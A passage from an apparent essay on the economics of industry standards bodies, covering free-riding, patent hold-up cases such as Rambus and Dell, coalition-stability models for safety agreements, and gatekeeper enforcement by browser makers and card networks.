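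The study found that contacts mattered more than patents, but its method probably understates the importance of patents. It mainly compared each firm with itself over four years, and a firm's patent position often changes little in that time. In a simpler comparison across firms, those that had declared more essential patents joined more committees. Qualcomm was an exception, with more than 200 declarations but fewer committees than the average firm in the study.

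### Too many sellers, too few users

The benefits of taking part reduce free-riding, but they don't necessarily attract the right people. Suppose two firms have designs that would work equally well, and the winner will earn an extra $4 million. Each firm spends money on engineers, papers and tests, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each will spend $1 million, because beyond that another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. Their combined $2 million is mostly wasted, since either design would have worked, but some of it may be useful because rivals have good reason to look for flaws in each other's work.

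Users, by contrast, each have too little at stake to pay for someone to represent them. If a better design would save 100,000 people $50 each, they would gain $5 million together, more than the two firms were fighting over, but none of them would pay an engineer's salary to save $50. A committee can therefore have too many people arguing over whose product wins and nobody arguing for a cheaper or safer one. In *Standards Stakeholders*, Updegrove (2019) makes the related point that looking at who is affected by a standard helps explain why some of them take part and others don't.

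The mobile phone study doesn't support the simplest version of this argument. Telecom operators buy the equipment that 3GPP specifies, and an operator that spends billions on a network has plenty of reason to send an engineer. Operators took part heavily. In the study, 20 of the 33 operators that came to the radio group's meetings supported at least one proposal, compared with 24 of the 46 other firms.

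Phone users are probably missing because their stakes are small, not because they are customers. All the firms in the study were operators, manufacturers or research companies, and none represented the people who would carry the phones. For a safety standard, the missing group also includes people who never buy the product, such as the neighbours of a building with bad wiring.

### Dues, sales, certificates and taxes

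Consortia usually fund themselves through dues, and the AI body that Hassabis proposed probably would too, since he expected most of its money to come from industry. Dues are predictable, and tiers can charge larger firms more. But only members pay dues, so raising them makes it more attractive to stay outside. Dues also do little to even out the cost of engineers' time, which is larger. A member that pays its dues but sends nobody to the meetings is still free-riding on the members that send people.

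Selling copies of a standard raises some money from outsiders. In *The Myth of Free Standards*, Bank (1998) called these sales the most significant source of funding for standards development and argued that giving standards away would worsen the imbalance between firms that contribute and firms that don't. Bank worked for Techstreet, which resells standards, so he had an interest in this conclusion.

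He was right that charging for a standard makes non-contributors pay something, but they usually pay very little compared with the cost of writing it. At $100 a copy, a publisher would have to sell 100,000 copies to bring in $10 million. The money also goes to the publisher, not to the companies whose engineers wrote the standard.

Charging for safety standards also discourages people from reading the rules that are supposed to protect them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing several European standards, most of them on toy safety, because they formed part of EU law. Free access is easier to defend in such cases, but somebody has to replace the lost income.

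Certification fees are a better way to charge free-riders. A firm pays when it wants to put the consortium's mark on a product, whether or not it helped write the standard. Bluetooth's adopters, for example, pay no dues but pay a fee to qualify their products. This works as long as customers or retailers care about the mark. But the certifier then depends on money from the firms it judges, which matters more when it is testing for safety than when it is testing whether a headset will connect.

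Public money can pay for work whose benefits are spread too widely for any one firm to fund it. Spring and Weiss proposed separating the parts of the process that private financing handles well from those it will undersupply, and saw some role for government in the second group. User representation is a good candidate for public funding. The EU already helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. But governments can free-ride too, since other countries can use a standard that one country's taxpayers paid for.

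Subsidies can also be wasted. If the three firms' benefits are $12 million, $5 million and $3 million, the first firm will write the standard anyway, so a grant only saves it money. If they are $8 million, $5 million and $3 million, a grant of slightly more than $2 million would lead the first firm to write the standard alone. A government would find it hard to tell these cases apart, and a firm that wanted the grant would always claim to be in the second case.

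## What members owe: patents and disclosure

Some firms that help write a standard expect to recover their costs through royalties on patents the standard uses. The other members can accept this if they know about the patents and the price in advance. Hold-up begins when a member keeps quiet about a patent until the others can no longer avoid using it.

### How hold-up works

Suppose a committee is choosing between two designs for a connector. Design A costs $1 less per unit to make than Design B, and manufacturers expect to sell 10 million units. Nobody has a patent on B, but one committee member has a patent on A and doesn't mention it.

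If the member had disclosed its patent, it could have charged at most $1 a unit, because the committee would have chosen B at any higher price. The invention is therefore worth $10 million.

Instead, the committee adopts A, believing it is free, and manufacturers equip their factories to make it. Replacing that equipment would cost $60 million, or $6 a unit. The member now reveals its patent and asks for $6.50 a unit. Switching to B would cost the manufacturers $7 a unit, counting the $1 saving they would lose, so they pay. The member collects $65 million for an invention worth $10 million, and the other $55 million comes from the cost of switching.

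A manufacturer can't abandon a standard alone, because its connectors would no longer fit anyone else's equipment. Teece and Sherry (2003), in *Standards Setting and Antitrust*, note that being "the odd man out" is often so expensive that firms have little practical choice but to follow a voluntary standard. Patterson argues that a patent holder should profit from the demand its invention creates, but not from demand that exists only because everyone's products work together. The principle is sensible, but a royalty is a single sum, and the patent holder and manufacturer will disagree about how much of it to attribute to each source of demand.

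### What consortia ask of patent holders

The mildest remedy is a duty to disclose. Members must tell the committee about patents, and sometimes patent applications, that the draft standard would use. In the connector example, disclosure would have been enough, because the committee could still have threatened to choose B.

Honest firms also have reasons to dislike this duty. Companies interviewed for *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) said that rivals often couldn't tell which patents in a large collection mattered to a given standard. Pointing out the relevant ones reveals a company's plans and may help competitors invent around those patents. A firm that discloses an idea too early can also lose its chance to patent it.

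Many bodies also ask for a licensing promise, usually to license the patent to anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. Europeans generally add "fair". This promise stops the holder from refusing a licence to a competitor, but the rules typically don't define "reasonable". The owner of the connector patent could argue that $6.50 is reasonable because manufacturers are paying it, while the manufacturers could argue that anything above $1 is unreasonable.

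Royalty-free licensing avoids the argument about price. Under the patent policy that W3C adopted in 2004, a company that joins a working group agrees to license any patent essential to the group's standard without charge. It can exclude a patent by naming it within 150 days of the first public draft, and W3C can then try to design around it. The rule is useful because a member that says nothing must license its patent for free. The member in the connector example, which earned $65 million by staying silent, would have earned nothing that way at W3C.

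### Dell and the VL-Bus

In 1992 the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), which included almost every large American computer maker, approved a design called VL-Bus that let personal computers display graphics faster. As part of the approval, members' representatives certified that they knew of no intellectual property the standard would violate. Dell, a member, had obtained a relevant patent in 1991.

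As Chiao and colleagues recount, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers with VL-Bus before Dell began telling other members that they were infringing its patent. The FTC also claimed that VESA could easily have adopted another design if it had known about the patent. Dell settled in November 1995, agreeing not to enforce the patent against manufacturers that used VL-Bus, and the FTC issued its final order the following year.

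Because Dell settled, no court tested the FTC's reasoning. But the FTC was in a strong position because VESA had asked its members a specific question before the vote, and Dell's answer was inconsistent with its patent.

### Rambus and the memory chips

Rambus designs computer memory but doesn't manufacture it, so it depends on licensing. In April 1990 it applied for a patent on a faster kind of memory chip. The application had a 62-page description and 150 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. Under American law, an applicant can add claims later, and they keep the original filing date if the original description supports them. A company could therefore watch a standard take shape and then write claims that cover it.

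Rambus joined JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, in February 1992. In a business plan that June, Rambus wrote that the chips JEDEC was standardising infringed some claims it had already filed, and that it could file more and then ask manufacturers for royalties. Its JEDEC representative later testified that he had worked with the company's patent lawyers on new claims, some intended to cover features he had seen at meetings. This evidence appears in the dissent in the Federal Circuit's *Rambus Inc. v. Infineon Technologies AG* (2003).

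In 1993 Rambus told JEDEC about one granted patent, but it never disclosed its pending applications. When members asked about its position in 1995, it declined to comment. It attended its last meeting that December and resigned in June 1996, but it continued to receive reports from people at the meetings, whom it called "Deep Throat" and "Secret Squirrel".

Starting in 1999, Rambus told manufacturers that two JEDEC standards, SDRAM and its successor DDR, used its patented technology. By then manufacturers had little choice but to follow the standards, which came to cover 90% of production. Patterson cites a press report that Rambus charged 3.5% of sales for patents used in a standard, compared with 0.75% for some of its other patents.

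JEDEC's patent rules were vague. Under the policy shown to members at meetings, committees were to avoid standards that required a patented item unless they had the technical information the patent covered. A manual from October 1993 mentioned an obligation to tell the meeting about patents and pending patents that "might be involved" in the work. Neither specified how closely a patent had to relate to the work, or when a member had to disclose.

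Rambus sued the chip maker Infineon in 2000, and Infineon accused Rambus of fraud. A jury agreed with Infineon. According to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2003), the punitive damages were $3.5 million, which the court later cut to $350,000.

The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, threw out the fraud finding by two votes to one. The majority found no wording that expressly required disclosure, but accepted that members had a duty to disclose because they had treated the policy as imposing one. It held that a member had to disclose a patent claim only if other firms would reasonably expect to need a licence under it to follow the standard, and only once formal work on that standard had begun.

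Rambus met that test for both standards. Its pending claims in the SDRAM period included features that the standard didn't use, so manufacturers could follow the standard without infringing them. Rambus had believed that its claims covered the standard, but the majority held that its beliefs were irrelevant. Members had already discussed some of the technologies that DDR would contain, but JEDEC didn't formally start work on that standard until December 1996, six months after Rambus resigned.

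The majority complained of "a staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's policy. It also pointed out that more than fifty companies had disclosed only sixty patents and five applications between them, which it took as further evidence that the duty was narrow. This evidence is weaker than the court suggested, since the same figures would result if many members were ignoring a broad duty. Judge Prost dissented because she thought the jury had heard enough to find fraud. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

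### The second case against Rambus

The FTC had meanwhile started its own case in 2002. An administrative judge dismissed it two years later, concluding that JEDEC's policy encouraged disclosure but did not require it, according to FindLaw's *Rambus Cleared*. An opposing brief, published by the FTC (2004), argued that every JEDEC participant who testified had understood disclosure to be mandatory.

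The FTC's commissioners overruled the judge in 2006 and found that Rambus had deliberately deceived JEDEC. They capped its royalties at 0.25% on SDRAM and 0.5% on DDR for three years, and at zero after that. The caps were their estimate of what Rambus could have negotiated before JEDEC committed to the standards. If the 3.5% rate reported in the press applied to DDR, Rambus was charging seven times the DDR cap.

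A federal appeals court in Washington set the orders aside in 2008, in a judgment available from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The commissioners had found that if Rambus had been honest, JEDEC would have either chosen other technology or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties. The court's main objection was that they couldn't say which. It held that merely avoiding such a promise doesn't break monopoly law, because a company with a lawful monopoly doesn't exclude competitors by charging more.

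The court suggested that high royalties would tend to attract competition. The commentary *Rambus Ruling Overturned* calls this reasoning a startling misunderstanding. The criticism seems fair, because sellers of rival memory technology can't easily take advantage of Rambus's high prices once computer makers have built their products around the standard.

The court also had serious doubts about the disclosure duty. To show that Rambus had broken it, the FTC had to argue that members were obliged to reveal unfinished work on new patent claims. Five former participants gave testimony supporting this, though some of it was ambiguous, and another disagreed. The judges thought competitors who were supposed to share such closely guarded secrets would have written a clear rule saying so.

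Vague wording was therefore decisive in the fraud case but only part of the problem in the FTC's case, where a clearer policy would still have left open what JEDEC would have done. Courts can still enforce a disclosure duty that is imperfectly worded. The Federal Circuit later held that Qualcomm had failed to meet its disclosure obligations to a group writing a video standard, H.264. IPWatchdog's *Patent Ambush* (2009) explains that Qualcomm had presented no evidence of any effort to disclose its patents before the standard came out. The article attributes the different outcomes to proof, not to any judicial approval of what Rambus was accused of doing.

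### What strict rules cost

Stricter disclosure rules can be hard to adopt. In 1993, ETSI proposed that a participant would automatically have to license any essential patent it failed to disclose within 180 days of the start of a project. ETSI abandoned the idea in 1995 under pressure from information technology firms.

A strict duty protects the firms that use a standard, but it lowers the reward for contributing a patented technology. A company with a valuable patent may take it to another body, or stay outside and demand royalties. Staying outside is worse for users, because a patent holder that never joined owes them neither disclosure nor reasonable terms.

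Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, analyse how a technology's sponsor chooses a standards body. Users are only partly informed about the technology's value. The body investigates what they don't know and decides whether to endorse the technology. An endorsement is more convincing from a body that often rejects technologies. The sponsor can also win users over with concessions, such as lower royalties.

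In the model, users adopt if, given the endorsement, they expect a + b + c to be at least zero. The term a is the value they can already see compared with their best alternative, b is the hidden quality that the body investigates, and c is the value of the concessions. The body considers both the sponsor's profit and the users' benefit, and the more weight it gives to profit, the more readily it endorses.

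Suppose the hidden quality b is equally likely to take any value from −5 to 5, and a is −2, so the technology looks somewhat worse than the alternative. Without concessions, users need approved technologies to have an average hidden quality of 2. The sponsor must choose a body that rejects everything below −1, which leaves a 60% chance of approval. If the sponsor makes a concession worth 1 to users, they need an average of only 1. The sponsor can then choose a body that rejects only what is below −3, which raises the chance of approval to 80%. Even if the concession cuts its profit on approval from $10 million to $8 million, its expected profit rises from $6 million to $6.4 million.

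Now suppose a is zero. Users will adopt the technology without concessions even if the body approves everything, so the sponsor can expect the full $10 million. It would lose money by going to a body with strict licensing rules. If this is right, sponsors that most need a strict body's approval tend to go to one, while firms with the most attractive technology go to lenient bodies.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lerner and Tirole show that a sponsor with few standards bodies to choose from must make more concessions than it would like. A body with no close substitute can therefore ask for more concessions.

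### Evidence from 59 rulebooks

Chiao and colleagues (2007) tested the model on the rules of 59 standards bodies as they stood in October 2002. They found the bodies by starting from a legal scholar's list and following references to others. Most worked in electronics, telecommunications or computing.

They gave each body a score from zero to four for how strongly it favoured sponsors. A body got one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. A second score measured the concessions a body demanded, based on its licensing terms and whether members had to accept binding settlement of disputes.

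Standards bodies that favoured sponsors more tended to demand less of their members. The correlation between the scores for these two traits was −0.53, which is fairly strong for such rough measures. Bodies that required royalty-free licences averaged 0.6 on the sponsor scale, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The relationship was stronger in fields where many bodies competed, as the researchers expected.

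Bodies that required members to disclose patents usually required RAND licensing too, and rarely required royalty-free licensing. The shares were 77% and 5%, compared with 15% and 38% among bodies that didn't require disclosure. This makes sense if a royalty-free promise also covers undisclosed patents, because users then have much less to fear from a member who doesn't disclose one.

The model also predicts that better technology will go to bodies friendlier to sponsors. The researchers couldn't measure quality directly, so they used the maturity of standards in each field as a proxy. Bodies in mature fields averaged 1.7 on the sponsor scale and the others 1.1, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The regression is hard to interpret because its printed coefficient has the opposite sign from the one described in the text.

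The main correlation is good evidence that bodies specialise, with some trying to attract sponsors and others protecting users. But the study compares rules at a single date and leaves out bodies that had already failed. It includes no cases of a firm leaving because the rules became stricter, so a consortium can't use it to estimate how much it would lose by tightening its own.

### The IEEE changes its terms

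A policy change at the IEEE in 2015 came closer to a test. The IEEE had long asked patent holders for letters promising RAND terms, and it now defined "reasonable" to exclude any value that comes from including the technology in the standard. In the connector example, that would mean $1 instead of $6.50. The policy recommended basing royalties on the value of the smallest saleable product that used the invention, such as a chip rather than a whole phone. It also barred firms that had made the promise from seeking a court order to stop sales, except in narrow circumstances. The US Justice Department said it had no plans to challenge the policy.

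Companies that buy licences generally welcomed the change. Several companies that sell them, including Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia, objected, and some refused to make promises on the new terms. The IEEE let those companies continue to take part, so they lost little by refusing.

Critics pointed to the number of refusals for Wi-Fi standards and argued that the policy had created the uncertainty it was meant to remove. Supporters replied that companies were still coming to meetings and the IEEE was still producing standards, including the one behind Wi-Fi 6. Both could be right, because a company with a large Wi-Fi business can't easily stay away from meetings, but it can attend and withhold its promise.

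In 2020 the Justice Department, under a different administration, withdrew much of its earlier support. The IEEE revised the policy in 2022, with effect from the start of 2023, retreating from its strictest terms after about eight years. The new version gave the parties more freedom in calculating royalties and made it easier to seek court orders against firms unwilling to take a licence. It's hard to know whether the IEEE retreated because the policy was harming the standards or because the companies that disliked it were too important to ignore.

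### Duties that are hard to evade

Teece and Sherry want standards bodies to set out their members' obligations clearly, rather than have competition authorities impose one policy on every body. In the Rambus case, the Federal Circuit said that a policy should define "what, when, how, and to whom the members must disclose". It also warned that interpreting a vague policy broadly after the fact would deter firms from joining, just as widespread cheating would. A precise policy therefore protects members that intend to comply as well as those that rely on them. A duty to report safety incidents, which AI developers have discussed, would need the same detail.

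Precise duties also need to continue after a member resigns. Rambus learned about technologies that later went into DDR and left before the duty to disclose began. W3C's policy holds a company that resigns late in the process to its licensing commitments for material already in the published draft. JEDEC could have required departing members to disclose any claims covering technology they had seen discussed. But an indefinite duty would make firms reluctant to attend even one meeting, so it needs to be limited, for example to drafts published before the member left.

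Refusing to license a patent must also have consequences, and how severe a body can make them depends on its alternatives. If another design is nearly as good, the committee can tell a patent holder to license on the committee's terms or be left out of the standard. If the patented technology is much better, or the holder can take it to a rival body, leaving it out may hurt the committee more than the holder.

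## Why firms adopt a standard, and why safety standards differ

Once a consortium has agreed on a text and dealt with the patents, firms still have to decide whether to adopt the standard. They compare the cost of adopting it with what they would lose by staying out, which can be very little for a safety standard.

In a simple example, six identical firms can each adopt a standard at a cost of 10. Each adopter creates a benefit of 3 for itself and for every other firm that receives it. Only adopters receive the benefit of a compatibility standard, because other products won't connect, but all six firms receive the benefit of a safety standard, whether or not they adopt it.

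| Firms adopting | Each adopter, either standard | Each outsider, compatibility | Each outsider, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | none left | none left |

Adopters do equally well under either standard. The whole difference is in what outsiders get.

### Compatibility: waiting for the others to move

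No firm adopts a compatibility standard alone, because it would spend 10 to gain 3. But once three others have adopted, a fourth firm nets 12 − 10 = 2 by joining them instead of nothing, and the last two have even more reason to adopt. All six firms end up adopting the standard and net 8 each. None will then abandon it, since a firm that doesn't use the standard gets zero.

The industry can also stay where it began, with each firm waiting for the others. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that firms with identical preferences and complete information avoid this trap. If our six firms choose one after another, the first can work out that the rest will follow. When information is incomplete, firms can stay with an inferior standard, a problem economists call excess inertia. Suppose the first firm thinks that either all the others will follow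 or none will. It gains 8 if they follow and loses 7 if they don't, so it should adopt only if it thinks the chance that they will follow is above 7 in 15, or about 47%.

Customers can cause the same problem. MacKie-Mason and Netz point out that customers may refuse to switch to a better system partly because they doubt that enough others will. *Network externalities and the deployment of security features and protocols* (2008) describes the same difficulty with some internet security measures, which become more valuable as more users adopt them, so early adopters may gain much less than they spend.

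A consortium is well suited to this problem, since its members can promise to adopt together. After that, it hardly needs to police them.

### Safety: waiting outside

A firm that adopts a safety standard gains 3 from its own adoption and spends 10, so adopting leaves it 7 worse off whatever the others do. If each firm decides alone, none adopts and all get zero, although each would get 8 if all adopted.

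Suppose instead that some firms sign an agreement to adopt the standard. Three signatories would lose 1 each, so at least four must sign for the signatories to gain. With four, each signatory gains 2 and each of the two outsiders gains 12.

A group is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). If M(k) is a member's payoff in a group of k firms and O(k) is an outsider's payoff when the group has k members, internal stability requires M(k) to be at least O(k − 1), and external stability requires O(k) to be at least M(k + 1).

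These definitions come from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), a study of cartels. Cartel members cut production to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that higher price and earn more than the members. The study quotes the economist George Stigler, who noted that the promoter of a merger gets from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyses treaties in similar terms because, like cartels, they cannot be enforced by a third party.

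A group of four firms passes the external test because a fifth would get 5 by joining and 12 by staying out. Whether it passes the internal test depends on what happens when a member leaves. If the other three keep taking precautions, a member gets 9 by leaving and 2 by staying, so it will leave. If the agreement lapses when membership falls below four, a member gets nothing by leaving, so it will stay.

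The threat to let the agreement lapse is believable because the remaining three firms would each lose 1 by carrying on. A rule requiring all six firms to sign would be less believable, because if one refused, the other five would still gain by going ahead. The same problem arises when firms share the cost of writing a standard.

Treaties often contain such a threshold. According to *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus 2004), the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the original signatories' emissions had ratified it.

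### Why the stable group is usually small

McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, show that in this kind of model the size of the stable group is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number. Here the ratio is 10/3, so the stable group has four members.

The formula implies that making precautions cheaper can lead fewer firms to adopt them. If research cut the cost of precautions from 10 to 7, three firms would be enough to make the agreement worthwhile, and the fourth would leave. The six firms' combined gain would rise only from 32 to 33, while the gain if all six adopted would rise from 48 to 66. The public is not among the six firms, so it might be worse off with three careful firms instead of four.

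Models in which members also choose how much to do usually predict small groups too. In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, a stable cartel has exactly three members, however many more firms the industry has. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) report in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that treaties in the early models typically had two or three members without extra incentives.

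Those results depend on assumptions about costs. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, split the decision to join into two steps. First, the new member matches what the others already do, which costs it more than it gains. Then every member of the enlarged group finds it worthwhile to do more, which benefits the newcomer. If the cost of each extra unit of precaution rises at a steady or increasing rate, the members' response is too small to keep more than three of them in the group. The response can be large enough to sustain a group of any size if that rate of increase falls over some range, for example because members can switch to a different technology.

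So the models don't prove that safety agreements must be small. Karp and Simon say laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game.

Treaties provide some evidence, although countries differ from firms. Finus counted 186 parties to the general convention on climate change, which set no specific limits, but only 38 that originally accepted emission ceilings under Kyoto. He also cites studies suggesting that the cuts countries made under several treaties were close to what they would have cut anyway. A long membership list can therefore mean that members promised very little.

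Firms may also join to avoid regulation. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example of two factories that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't do it voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut two units and keep $64. If they shared the cut voluntarily, each would keep $96. But if one firm refused, it would keep the full $100, because the other would rather cut all four units itself and keep $84 than pay the tax.

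The regulator gets its 16 units even though one firm does nothing. But concentrating the cuts in one factory is wasteful, and the firms together earn $8 less than they would have earned before tax if the regulator had imposed the tax. Dawson and Segerson also quote a European survey that found small and medium-sized firms tended to free-ride heavily on agreements made through trade associations.

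### When members can cheat

The threat of collapse works only if the members know when someone has stopped complying. A firm that secretly skips its precautions remains a member while the others keep complying. McEvoy and Stranlund therefore add an independent inspector, paid by the members, who audits them at random and can impose fines.

In our example, a cheating member saves 10 but loses the 3 that its own precautions would have given it, so it gains 7. The chance of an audit multiplied by the fine must be at least 7 to deter it. If the inspector audits one member in four, the fine must be at least 28. A consortium whose worst penalty is expulsion might struggle to impose a penalty that large.

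Inspection also changes the size of the group. If it costs each member 3, each member's total cost rises to 13. A group of four would no longer gain but a group of five would, so the stable group grows to five. If inspection cost more than 8, even a group of six would lose, and no agreement would form. McEvoy and Stranlund found that, in general, inspection costs make fewer agreements worth making but increase the number of members in those that do form.

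That result is less encouraging in practice than in theory. Inspection attracts a fifth firm only because the agreement is now worthless without that firm. The founders of a safety body still have to persuade five firms to sign while the sixth gets 15 for doing nothing.

### A benefit only for members

A consortium can instead give each member a benefit, worth s, that outsiders can't get. A member of the full group then gets 8 + s, while a firm that leaves gets 15. All six stay if s is more than 7, which is the 10 a firm spends on precautions minus the 3 it gains from its own precautions. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the group, so if s is above 7, each firm would adopt the standard even if it expected no other firm to.

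*Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* has a similar result for treaties that give members extra benefits. Any group that no member wants to leave expands until it includes everyone.

In our model, however, a perk that is too small can make matters worse. Suppose s is 5. In a group of four, each member gets 7. If one leaves, the other three still gain by carrying on, so the leaver gets 9. The same thing happens in a group of three. The departures stop at two, because one firm alone would lose money and the agreement would lapse. A moderately useful perk therefore cuts the number of careful firms from four to two. A real consortium might avoid this by offering the perk only if four firms take part, but it would have to be willing to withdraw the perk while the remaining members still wanted it.

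An exit cost, by contrast, can produce larger stable groups, as Grabisch and colleagues found. With an exit charge of 8, all six of our firms would stay once they had joined. But the charge would not get the sixth firm to join, since it would get 15 by staying out.

### What the model leaves out

Real firms are unequal. A firm that expects to gain 12 from its own precautions will take them even if no other firm does, like the large member in Olson's theory. If the firms whose precautions matter most gain least from an agreement, the others may have to pay them to join. Finus notes that such payments are also subject to free-riding.

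Firms also deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose all six adopt the standard each year and have agreed to stop adopting it for good if anyone cheats. A firm that cheats gets 15 this year and nothing afterwards, while an honest firm gets 8 every year. Honesty is more profitable if firms value next year's money at about 47% or more of this year's. Most firms probably do, provided they expect cheating to be noticed and expect to be in business for a while.

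But the five firms punish the cheat by dropping their own precautions, which hurts them too. They would be better off forgiving the cheat, and a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Barrett allowed for this in his repeated model and still found that agreements could do little. With a safety standard, this punishment also raises a moral objection, because the public would bear much of the harm.

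Reputation can make precautions worth more to the firm that takes them, if customers can tell careful firms from careless ones. Liability can do the same. If skipping the precautions exposes a firm to an extra 7 or more in expected damages, the firm has enough reason to take them without a consortium. The effect of liability depends on victims being able to prove what went wrong and on the firm having enough money to pay them.

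The model also assumes that each adopter adds the same amount of protection, but sometimes one careless firm can undo everyone else's work. If our six firms each received their benefit of 18 only when all of them adopted, none would leave, because a firm that left would be 8 worse off. Karp and Simon mention treaty models in which increasing returns change the game in this way, so that members need to coordinate rather than resist a temptation to leave. But this incentive to stay exists only if the careless firm shares in the damage.

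### Certification marks and licences

The most familiar members-only benefit is the right to use a certification logo. The Wi-Fi Alliance, a trade group founded in 1999, owns the Wi-Fi name and certifies products that connect wirelessly using the IEEE's standards. Anyone can build a product to those standards, but only members can have it certified and use the logo. The logo is worth paying for because shops and phone companies don't want to handle complaints about devices that don't connect.

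Bluetooth's members also license the patents needed for the standard to one another, but only for products that have completed the group's qualification process. A manufacturer that skips the process loses its right to use the Bluetooth name and may also be infringing patents.

It is harder for firms to get the same value from a safety mark. Buyers soon find out whether a headset connects, so the Bluetooth name keeps its meaning even if testing is a little lax. Few buyers ever find out whether a product's safety tests were thorough. A safety mark may therefore be worth less than 7 because nobody trusts it, or more than 7 to a firm that can get it without doing the work.

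A patent licence is valuable only if the standard contains technology that firms want, and a safety standard that lists precautions may contain none.

### The CA/Browser Forum

Sometimes a gatekeeper supplies the missing incentive by denying something valuable to firms that don't comply. Insurers have done this in nuclear power, a regulator does it in American stockbroking, and browser makers do it with the companies that vouch for websites.

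A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a file issued by a company called a certificate authority. The authority is supposed to check that whoever asks for the certificate controls the site's address. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust. If a certificate comes from any other authority, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site, so a careless one endangers sites that bought their certificates elsewhere. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and obtained a false certificate for Google's websites, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

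Certificate authorities and browser makers have met in the CA/Browser Forum since 2005. Members vote on rules for issuing certificates and cancelling faulty ones. A proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so either group can block it. Under its bylaws, the Forum has no regulatory power over its members.

Browser makers can get around the Forum's voting rules, which look balanced, by rejecting certificates that don't meet their own requirements. In 2019 the Forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, to limit how long a faulty one could do harm. The browser side voted unanimously in favour, but the certificate authorities voted 20 to 11 against, and the proposal failed. A few months later Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days.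 Other browser makers followed, and the authorities had to comply.

In 2025 Apple proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages to 47 days by 2029. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. Some may have been convinced by the argument, and some sell software that renews certificates automatically. But they also knew that Apple had imposed a shorter limit on its own after they rejected one in 2019.

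### Symantec and Entrust

Browser makers have also used this power against large authorities. In 2015 Google caught Symantec, then one of the biggest, issuing test certificates for Google's own addresses without permission. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, reported more improper certificates. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise outside companies that checked applicants for it, and that the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 had been issued improperly.

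Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in stages. In August 2017, Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in a version released in October 2018, about 19 months after Google first proposed the change.

Browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days. Its breach was more urgent, but Symantec was also much harder to remove. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, and rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Users who see warnings on sites they need may switch to a browser that still opens them, so a browser maker takes less risk if its competitors act too. A large authority can therefore expect browser makers to give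 it more time than a small one.

The certificate authority Entrust lost the trust of browser makers even though nobody had broken into its systems. Early in 2024 it issued about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information, and it didn't cancel them within the five days the rules allowed. The missing information posed little direct danger. But in June Google cited several years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, and said that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did the same. Customers could keep using their existing certificates until they expired, so they had time to move. Entrust began reselling another authority's certificates and in early 2025 sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

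For a certificate authority, s is close to the value of its whole public website business, because almost nobody will pay for a certificate that browsers reject. A consortium could offer far less through a mark or a vote. It also helps that outsiders can check the work, because authorities log nearly all their website certificates in public records. Ayer found the Symantec certificates through these records.

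This arrangement gives a few browser makers great power over another industry. Google is also a certificate authority, so it helps decide which of its competitors can stay in business. The public record of each case makes abuse harder, but a company that thinks Google has treated it unfairly has no right of appeal like ANSI's.

### Payment cards

Card companies have similar power over shops. A thief who steals card numbers from one shop can use them at others, and banks bear part of the loss, so a shop left to itself will probably spend too little on security. In 2006 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB set up a council to maintain a shared security standard for anyone who handles card data. The council writes the standard but leaves enforcement to the card companies, which can fine the banks that process a shop's payments. The banks usually pass the fines on to the shop.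 In the worst case, a shop can lose the ability to take cards.

Nearly every shop that takes cards is formally subject to the standard, but many don't follow all of it. Verizon, which sells security assessments, reported that fewer than 28% of the organisations it reviewed in 2019 had stayed fully compliant. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and hackers stole the details of about 40 million cards from it before the end of the year. An annual assessment can miss a lot, and outsiders have no equivalent of the public certificate records to check it against. The card companies also earn fees on every sale, so they have much more reason to fine a large retailer than to cut it off.

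## Safety programmes that industries ran themselves

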